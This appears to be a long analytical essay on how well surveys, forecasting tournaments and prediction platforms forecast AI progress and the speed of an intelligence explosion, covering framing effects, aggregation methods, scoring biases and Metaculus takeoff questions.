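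HLMI is also an awkward starting point for measuring an intelligence explosion. The feedback loop only needs AI that can do AI research, while HLMI also requires machines that can do physical work such as surgery and wiring. Someone who expects the loop to start years before machines can do every physical task would expect much of the takeoff to happen before HLMI, and so could give a low chance of a dramatic speed-up after it.

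The word "could" creates a different problem in the argument question. A respondent might accept that the loop could make progress ten times faster and still think it probably won't. The median of 41–60% is therefore not quite a forecast of an intelligence explosion. In the organisers' summary, the median participant did not expect one but took the possibility seriously.

Respondents also estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. This gives some support to people who expect bottlenecks, since a software-driven explosion depends on a huge increase in research effort. But the differences between the inputs were fairly small, and so many people answered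 0% or 100% that the organisers suspected some had misunderstood the question.

### Why the takeoff answers hardly changed

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date by which surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, but their median answers about takeoff did not change.

This could reflect settled opinion. ChatGPT, released between the two surveys, was evidence that human-level AI might come sooner, but it gave little evidence about how fast AI would improve after it could do every task. Researchers could reasonably revise their timelines without revising their views on takeoff speed.

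The medians could also have stayed the same because respondents gave round numbers to an unfamiliar question. Someone who has never thought about the two years after HLMI may write 10% or 20% to mean "unlikely" and 80% to mean "probably, eventually". A new sample would then produce the same medians regardless of what had happened in AI between surveys.

Medians can also hide changes in opinion when many people choose the same round number. Suppose that, of 300 people, 120 answer less than 20%, 60 answer exactly 20%, and 120 answer more. If 25 people in the low group raise their forecasts from 5% to 50%, the median stays at 20%, although the mean rises by almost four percentage points. The median answer to the argument question is even less sensitive to such changes, because the middle band is 20 points wide.

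The medians alone can't show which explanation is right. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so other researchers can check how much the answers cluster on round numbers and whether the rest of the distribution moved. A better test would be to ask the same people again a few weeks later. Those with settled views should give much the same answers. Until someone does this, the stable medians are weak evidence that AI researchers have a considered view of takeoff speed.

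### Turning individual answers into a date

The takeoff medians come straight from people's answers. Dates such as 2047 require more processing, because each person gave only three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. The organisers fitted a gamma curve to each person's points. This is a standard curve for waiting times, with a probability density proportional to:

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

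Here t is the number of years from now, k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years closely fits the answers of someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. The curve reaches those probabilities after 5, 20 and 53 years. The organisers then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year (linear pooling) and found when the average reached 50%.

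Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every point exactly. This hardly changed the group's forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

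Two other choices mattered much more. Adamczewski took the median of people's probabilities for each year instead of the mean, and combined the answers about HLMI with answers to a similar question about occupations:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
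| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The organisers' own figure for a 50% chance of automating all occupations is 2116, slightly later than the one in the table.)

The year 2843 is a result of averaging respondents' probabilities. If more than a fifth of respondents think an event will almost certainly not happen for centuries, the mean probability cannot reach 80% until their probabilities start to rise. Averaging the dates would have distorted the result more, because the organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years. The mean estimate of when full automation of occupations would reach a 10% chance was about 500,000 years from now, compared with a median of 40 years.

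Adamczewski was confident that the flexible curves were an improvement, but had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. The reanalysis therefore shows that reasonable ways of processing the same answers can move the date by decades, not that 2073 is right and 2047 wrong.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which a single date does not show. A quarter gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Yet when the organisers asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Many apparently did not know how widely their colleagues' views varied.

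### How the wording changed the answers

The organisers tested whether small changes in wording would affect the forecasts, and the effects were large. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others forecast when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

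The organisers do not know why the occupation and task questions produced different answers, but there are several possible reasons. People who answered the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought about when employers would replace workers, although both questions told them not to.

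A second experiment changed only the form of the answer. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. The effect also appears without any curves, since the median person in the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median person in the second gave it 30%.

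In a third method, respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extrapolating that pace gave a median of 19 years until their area reached human level, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations in the direct forecasts.

Most respondents probably worked out an answer on the spot, starting from whatever the question suggested. People with a firm date in mind would not double it just because a question asked for a probability instead of a number of years. Adamczewski notes that some of the apparent disagreement between experts may be expert opinion that is "undefined or unstable".

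The takeoff questions were not tested this way. They specified periods of two and thirty years and asked for probabilities, the form that produced later dates for HLMI. If the effect were the same size for takeoff, asking for a number of years would halve the rough estimates of eight or nine years and twenty years. Nobody knows whether it would be, but a future survey could easily find out by giving each version to half its respondents.

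Changes in the forecasts over time are more reliable than the forecast dates. The question wording stayed the same, so any bias it introduced should affect each survey similarly. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is much too large to be chance. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### The case for using the answers anyway

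*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that the framing effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts, and says the forecasts should not be treated as a reliable guide to the truth. It argues that AI researchers are still among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and how it has progressed. The average of many poor guesses can also be fairly accurate.

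However, averaging helps only when people's errors differ, so that guesses that are too early largely cancel out those that are too late. If the form of the question pushes almost everyone towards later dates, averaging 2,778 answers will give a precise estimate with the same bias.

AI Impacts also argues that even uncertain guesses can correct false beliefs about what researchers think, such as the belief that nobody who works in AI worries about its risks. This argument is strong, and it applies to takeoff as well. A minister who has heard that serious researchers dismiss an intelligence explosion can learn from the surveys that the typical respondent thought the argument for one had about an even chance of being correct.

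The other is much like the usual answer to Keith's objection to pooling, which is that policymakers have to guess anyway, and the open guesses of many informed people may be better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is reasonable as long as nobody relies on the exact numbers. An estimated 20% chance of explosive progress within two years is a good reason to study the possibility, but a poor basis for choosing between a policy that is better at 15% and one that is better at 25%.

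### Interviews with 25 researchers

Questionnaires reveal very little about why people answer as they do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

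Seventeen of the 25 participants described a broadly similar path towards automated AI research. First, AI tools speed up researchers' work, especially coding. AI then takes over whole parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally it runs complete research projects by itself. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

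The AI researchers interviewed disagreed about what would happen once AI could do most of the research. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of AI improving itself in this way, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned limits on data. The same dispute between feedback and bottlenecks divides forecasters.

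Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

Participants gave several explanations for this difference. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, and some of them see new systems before the public does. Academics remembered decades of broken promises in AI and worked in a culture that rewards criticism. One participant said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who already believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join AI companies, and companies have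 a financial reason to encourage investors to believe in it too.

If company researchers are more confident because they have seen better evidence, outsiders should give their views extra weight. If people who were already confident are the ones who choose to work at these companies, their confidence adds much less. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations because they recorded each person's views only once. The four former company researchers held mixed views, but they are too few to settle the question. A study could track whether researchers' forecasts change after they move from universities to companies.

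Some of the evidence may also become harder for outsiders to see. Twenty participants gave a clear answer about whether companies would release AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it for their own use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. If companies do keep it to themselves, academics and independent forecasters might be judging takeoff speed from systems well behind the best ones.

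Participants also suggested evidence that might change their minds, such as AI making researchers ten times as productive, or AI training a working model with very little human help. One company researcher planned around the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The researcher assumed that this length would double every four months and that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away, or about 20 months. This forecast is useful because anyone can check it, but it only covers how soon AI can do long projects. Someone could get it right and still be wrong about how quickly AI research would speed up afterwards.

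### Who agreed to talk

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. They looked for critics as well as believers, but their methods mostly reached people who already had some interest in the subject.

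Differences in willingness to be interviewed could distort the results. Suppose 30% of the 182 people invited expected an intelligence explosion. If 25% of them accepted but only 9% of the others did, about 14 of the 25 participants would expect one, and a minority view among those invited would look like a majority view.

For this reason, the counts are not estimates of what AI researchers in general believe, and Field and colleagues do not present them that way. In addition, the first author alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, and an AI model, Claude, did some of the sorting. The interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive.

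Impressions of whole research communities need similar care. Participants familiar with AI research in China described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but this evidence comes from the impressions of very few people. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than other respondents. These findings could both be true, since a person can expect HLMI soon and a slow takeoff after it.

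Two smaller interview studies focused on how AI research works. Owen asked eight researchers about the tasks in their jobs and when AI might be able to do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers to imagine that AI had fully automated AI research, and discussed where the extra labour would speed up progress and what would hold it back. These samples are too small to show what the profession thinks, but the researchers can describe how long an experiment takes and what usually delays their team, which they know far better than the length of a takeoff.

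## The 2022 forecasting tournament and other AI forecasts that can now be scored

Surveys of AI researchers show what the profession expects, but not how well it predicts AI progress. Enough forecasts made since 2022 can now be scored to give some idea of its accuracy. Most of them underestimated how fast AI would progress, though the best-known misses make the underestimation look worse than it was.

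### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were apparently 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A post by the institute and Rose Hadshar reverses these numbers, but its own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the questions on AI risk, which is more than the 80 it reports in total.

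Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term questions that stand in for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The institute therefore rewarded good explanations as well as accuracy. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and each team wrote up its main arguments. For dates after 2030, the institute also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

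The two groups' final forecasts were far apart. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters at 0.38%.

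Such small numbers are rough. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. The effect is probably smaller for people used to probabilities, but nobody had tested it on the tournament's participants.

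Participants debated for four months and could earn money by persuading others, but neither side changed its views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result could prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

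Participants also gave more mundane reasons. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the details had faded. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he said he would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, including how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

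The tournament had no question about takeoff speed or superintelligence. The closest question was in a later survey, where the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or would transform the world about as profoundly. The median chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by then was only 3.75%. Many superforecasters apparently doubted that even AI of that kind would make the economy grow so fast.

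### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. (The 172 presumably include the same question asked for several dates.) Four of the results concerned AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
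| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. All four came from improvements in the same kind of language model, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. A ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in the experts' favour is therefore more realistic than the 65 to 1 or so obtained by multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would then give the experts about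 72% of the weight on similar questions.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which is 60 times the actual amount.

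The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI. They may have understood AI better, or they may just have expected more of the technology they worked on, which happened to be right in one field and wrong in the other. In a later survey, the superforecasters were the ones who expected faster progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that their median date for AI to beat top human forecasters was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Superforecasters know forecasting best, so here too the people closest to a subject expected the fastest change.

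Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation.

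But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Even the group median did no better than extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which are easy for such rules. That explanation is fair, but it also means that most of the 38 questions did not test whether anyone could foresee a change of pace, as a takeoff forecaster must.

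### The AI Digest survey

In a narrower exercise around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast only where AI would be on 31 December 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, whom AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was far more bullish than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

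| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
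| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median benchmark forecasts were good, and forecasters overestimated one of the five. The FrontierMath median of 40% looks very accurate, but this was partly luck, because it combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already above the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before o3 was about 30 points too low, while the one made after it was about 10 points too high.

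RE-Bench matters most for takeoff. It gives AI systems tasks such as making a program run faster on a chip or training a small language model, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) calls it one of the best available indicators of how much AI will speed up AI research. The forecasters expected AI to pass the human baseline within the year, and it did, though the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. The tasks also give quicker feedback than real research and have less going on in parallel, so an AI system could do well on them and still be unable to run a research project.

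The forecasters' worst error was underestimating the companies' revenue, partly because the starting figure they were shown was out of date. Many also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold, when it grew 4.8-fold. Even threefold growth from the true figure at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion a year, would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting about 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

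Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges did. That is excellent calibration compared with earlier technology forecasts, although hundreds of ranges for five related outcomes are much weaker evidence than ranges for hundreds of separate outcomes would be. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the answer.

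### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their forecasts of long-run risks were all close to zero. If the more accurate forecasters had shared a view of those risks, that would have been a reason to adopt it.

Part of the reason may be noise. Questions do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones when nearly everyone can score well by predicting no change. A deeper problem is that the participants most worried about AI and those least worried mostly agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, so the results could hardly show which group forecast better.

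The AI Digest survey produced much the same result. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups scored about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but a gap that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time if there were no real difference. Individual results don't clearly favour either side. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the project's staff, known for expecting very fast progress, came 10th and 16th out of 413. They did worst on questions where they had expected too much.

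Benchmarks may never settle this disagreement, as an example from Epoch AI shows. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of about 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Erdil could predict every score correctly and still think that the hardest work had barely begun. For the same reason, the AI Futures Project calls it naive to conclude from accurate benchmark forecasts that those forecasters' median of 2030 for human-level machines is on track.

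The tournament's four AI results give some reason to trust the experts over the superforecasters on AI. But they are relevant to takeoff only if whatever helped the experts, whether knowledge of language models or general optimism about technology, also helps predict what happens once AI does the research.

### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) widened the comparison to include company leaders and published forecasts by individuals, including his own. Looking back over 18 months, he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. A reader would have done well to expect what the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

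Some forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people on the same forecasting panel expected. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, the scenario was too fast, as events moved at 70–90% of its speed.

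Todd blames two mistakes for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread percentages. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% after another year and a half, while doubling every six months gives 32%. At low scores, doubling was usually closer.

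Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### Millennium Prize problems and early answers

The most striking miss was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved before AI took them on. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median forecast for the first AI solution was 27 years away, in about 2050. The next round, in December 2024, put it at about 2054, according to Todd. In 2025 the median expert on a forecasting panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

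It would be wrong to read this as an error of 24 years. A median of 27 years means a 50% chance of a longer wait and a 50% chance of a shorter one. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that the event happens within T years is:

1 − 2^(−T/27)

For three years this gives 7%. Todd, who was far more bullish than the surveyed researchers on most things, gave 7% by the end of 2027, and the panel's median for 2027 was 10%. All of them should lose some credit, but events with a 7% or 10% chance do happen, and observers noticed this forecast because the outcome was so dramatic.

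Scoring questions as soon as they are answered also creates a systematic bias. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 different milestones a median of ten years each, again with a constant yearly chance. After three years, about 19 of them will have happened, all long before the forecaster's median date. The other 81 are still open, and none can be called late until ten years have passed. A reviewer who looks only at the settled questions will therefore find 19 forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast, and may conclude that the forecaster badly underestimates progress.

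Any question that asks when something will happen has this problem, because it can be resolved early only if the event happens. The remedy is to choose a date in advance and score every question on that date, including those where nothing happened. In the example, the forecaster had given each milestone a 19% chance of happening within three years, and 19% of them did.

The tournament's Olympiad question had this flaw because it asked in which year AI would win gold, so it would have stayed open if AI had failed in 2025. Excluding that question raises the average probability that forecasters gave to the remaining AI results, to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, so the tournament's evidence of underestimation doesn't depend on the Olympiad result.

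Todd's scorecard is more exposed to bias from early scoring, because he published it in October 2026, when several of the forecasts were for the end of the year. Since scores and revenues mostly go up, a forecast can be proved too low at any time, but it can't be proved too high until its date. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 looked too high to him in October, but it still had two months to run. The forecasts that were already far too low still count as misses, but the scorecard can't yet show how many others will turn out too high.

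The AI Digest survey avoided the bias by asking for values on a single date and waiting until that date to score them. It also found the least underestimation, at least on benchmarks. The fairer questions may not be the only reason, because its participants were unusually bullish and may have been better than most at forecasting AI.

### Underestimating AI and underestimating takeoff

Even after allowing for this bias, the tournament's experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Whether they would also underestimate a takeoff depends on why their forecasts were too low. Suppose a forecaster expects AI's abilities, on some index, to double every year, and they actually double every eight months. After three years, the forecast is 8 times the starting level and the true value is about 23 times. The forecaster has underestimated the level almost threefold but hasn't missed any acceleration,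 because the growth rate was constant.

Forecasters may make a similar error about takeoff, since some of the recent misses were about the pace itself. Todd gave too little weight to the faster trend continuing, and none of his explanations would prevent the same mistake about a larger acceleration. AI Digest's forecasters saw revenue growing two- to threefold a year and did not expect it to grow nearly fivefold. McCluskey found that many superforecasters took the progress of 2022 for the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. Someone who discounts evidence of fast progress for that reason will probably also discount the argument for an intelligence explosion.

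Forecasts of AGI have also gone wrong for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive from how much computing power it might need and how quickly companies were getting it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges her estimate, around the 2050s, to be roughly twenty years too late, although self-improvement had barely begun to matter. Tom Davidson's later version of the model added self-improvement, which moved the median only from 2053 to 2043. Most of Cotra's error must therefore have come from ordinary inputs such as spending and algorithms. Correcting those brings the forecast date closer but doesn't show how fast AI would improve after AGI.

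Which forecasters were right also depends on the measure. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI would get much better very quickly, which he thinks was clearly right, from the prediction that it would transform the world, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. If takeoff is judged by world output, as Christiano judges it, forecasters who expected little economic change so far have been correct. The revenue figures count against that view, but $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world economy.

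The second answer seems stronger for takeoff measured by economic growth, where forecasters have not underestimated the pace so far. The question is more open for the pace of AI research. The speed-up that began in 2024 is the only recent change of pace on which forecasters have a record, and many expected at least part of it to fade. It came before AI was doing much of the research, so it tested whether forecasters would believe a new trend, not whether they could predict when a feedback loop would start one.

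## Prediction platforms, markets and questions that may never resolve

The most direct public forecast of takeoff speed comes from the Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), which asks how long it will take to get from the first "weak" AGI to the first superintelligent AI. By 2026, 357 people had answered. Their answers may not be scored until 2200, whereas AI Digest's forecasters knew that theirs would be scored within about a year.

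### From weak AGI to superintelligence

The clock starts when a single AI system can do four things, which Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* lists:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by passing for human in text conversations
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
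- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The system must also be unified enough to explain, for example, how it answered an exam question. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

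The interval ends when an AI can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best human in each field, or can learn to within seven days. The tasks include Nobel-level science, cooking, psychotherapy and professional sport, though the AI may design a separate robot for each. The interval could therefore continue for years after an AI surpassed every scientist if it still lacked a robot that could play football as well as the best human players.

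| Date | Median (months) | Middle half of the forecast (months) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1–142 | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2–120 | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.5–135 | 332 |
| July–October 2026 | 28.1 | 8.5–117 | 357 |

The median is a third lower than when casens's question stood at 42 months, but the range is more informative. The top of the range is still about 14 times the bottom, and in July 2025 Metaculus users gave a 12% chance that the gap would exceed 50 years.

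The starting event has not officially happened. In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus question about weak AGI was still open, with a median date of 3 September 2027. The median had been 2 October 2027 in November 2024, so it moved by only a month while the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 94%. One likely reason is that the criteria depend on tests nobody has much reason to run. AI companies earn nothing from models that play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which the criteria do not allow.

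Late testing shortens the measured takeoff. If superintelligence arrives in January 2032, a takeoff measured from September 2027 lasts 52 months. If nobody runs the tests until September 2029, the measured takeoff is 28 months, even though AI has progressed at the same pace.

Metaculus has a second, stricter question about "general AI", which adds an adversarial Turing test and a robotic assembly task, according to the Longterm Wiki. Its median date is 8 November 2030, 38 months after the median for weak AGI. The choice of starting point therefore shifts the estimated date of superintelligence by more than the 28-month median gap to superintelligence. Adding 28 months to the weak-AGI date puts superintelligence in January 2030, before general AI. The older Metaculus essay found the same contradiction when the two AGI dates were fifteen years apart.

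Part of the contradiction comes from adding medians. Both forecasts have long upper tails, so the median of the total wait is longer than the sum of the two medians. If the two waits are independent, a rough calculation puts the median date for superintelligence around the start of 2032, a little over a year after the date for general AI.

A companion question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), concerns a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions instead of acting in the world. An oracle needs no robots, so it should arrive sooner than full superintelligence. Its median in October 2025 was 22.4 months, about ten months shorter. Yet forecasters gave the oracle a 25% chance of taking more than 13 years, while the equivalent figure for full superintelligence was 11 years. Unless the oracle's criteria are harder to meet, these forecasts are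 inconsistent. Only 240 people had answered the oracle question, so the two groups may have had different views.

When Metaculus pools forecasts, it gives more weight to recent ones and does not weight people by their past accuracy. The recency weighting keeps old opinions from dominating, but few people answer a question like this in any one year, so the median can move because of who happened to answer. Between October 2025 and the latest figure, the number of forecasters rose by only 25.

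The 28-month figure is also weak evidence about economic takeoff. On another Metaculus question, which only 35 people answered, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, well below the 19% needed to double output in four years.

### Rewards that come too late

The question about superintelligence closes in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200. Metaculus rewards accuracy mainly with points, but even money would be a weak incentive that far ahead. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1,000 in 2200 is worth about 21 cents in 2026.

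The question can resolve sooner if superintelligence arrives, so someone who expects a gap of two years might live to receive a reward, while someone who expects a century will not. People who already expect a fast takeoff therefore have the most reason to work hard on their forecasts.

Even on questions that resolve soon, a badly designed reward can encourage people to misreport their beliefs. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and several similar platforms is not "proper", which means a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by reporting something they don't believe.

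### Reciprocal scoring

When the outcome will come too late to score forecasts, organisers can reward people for predicting something that will be known sooner. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on without talking to each other.

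Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other can do so without any research. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. All three could write zero, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three will do the research regardless, anyone who writes zero loses the prize, so the only stable outcome is for all of them to do the research.

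This solution assumes that careful research leads everyone to the same answer, but one careful person may estimate eight months for takeoff and another fifteen years.

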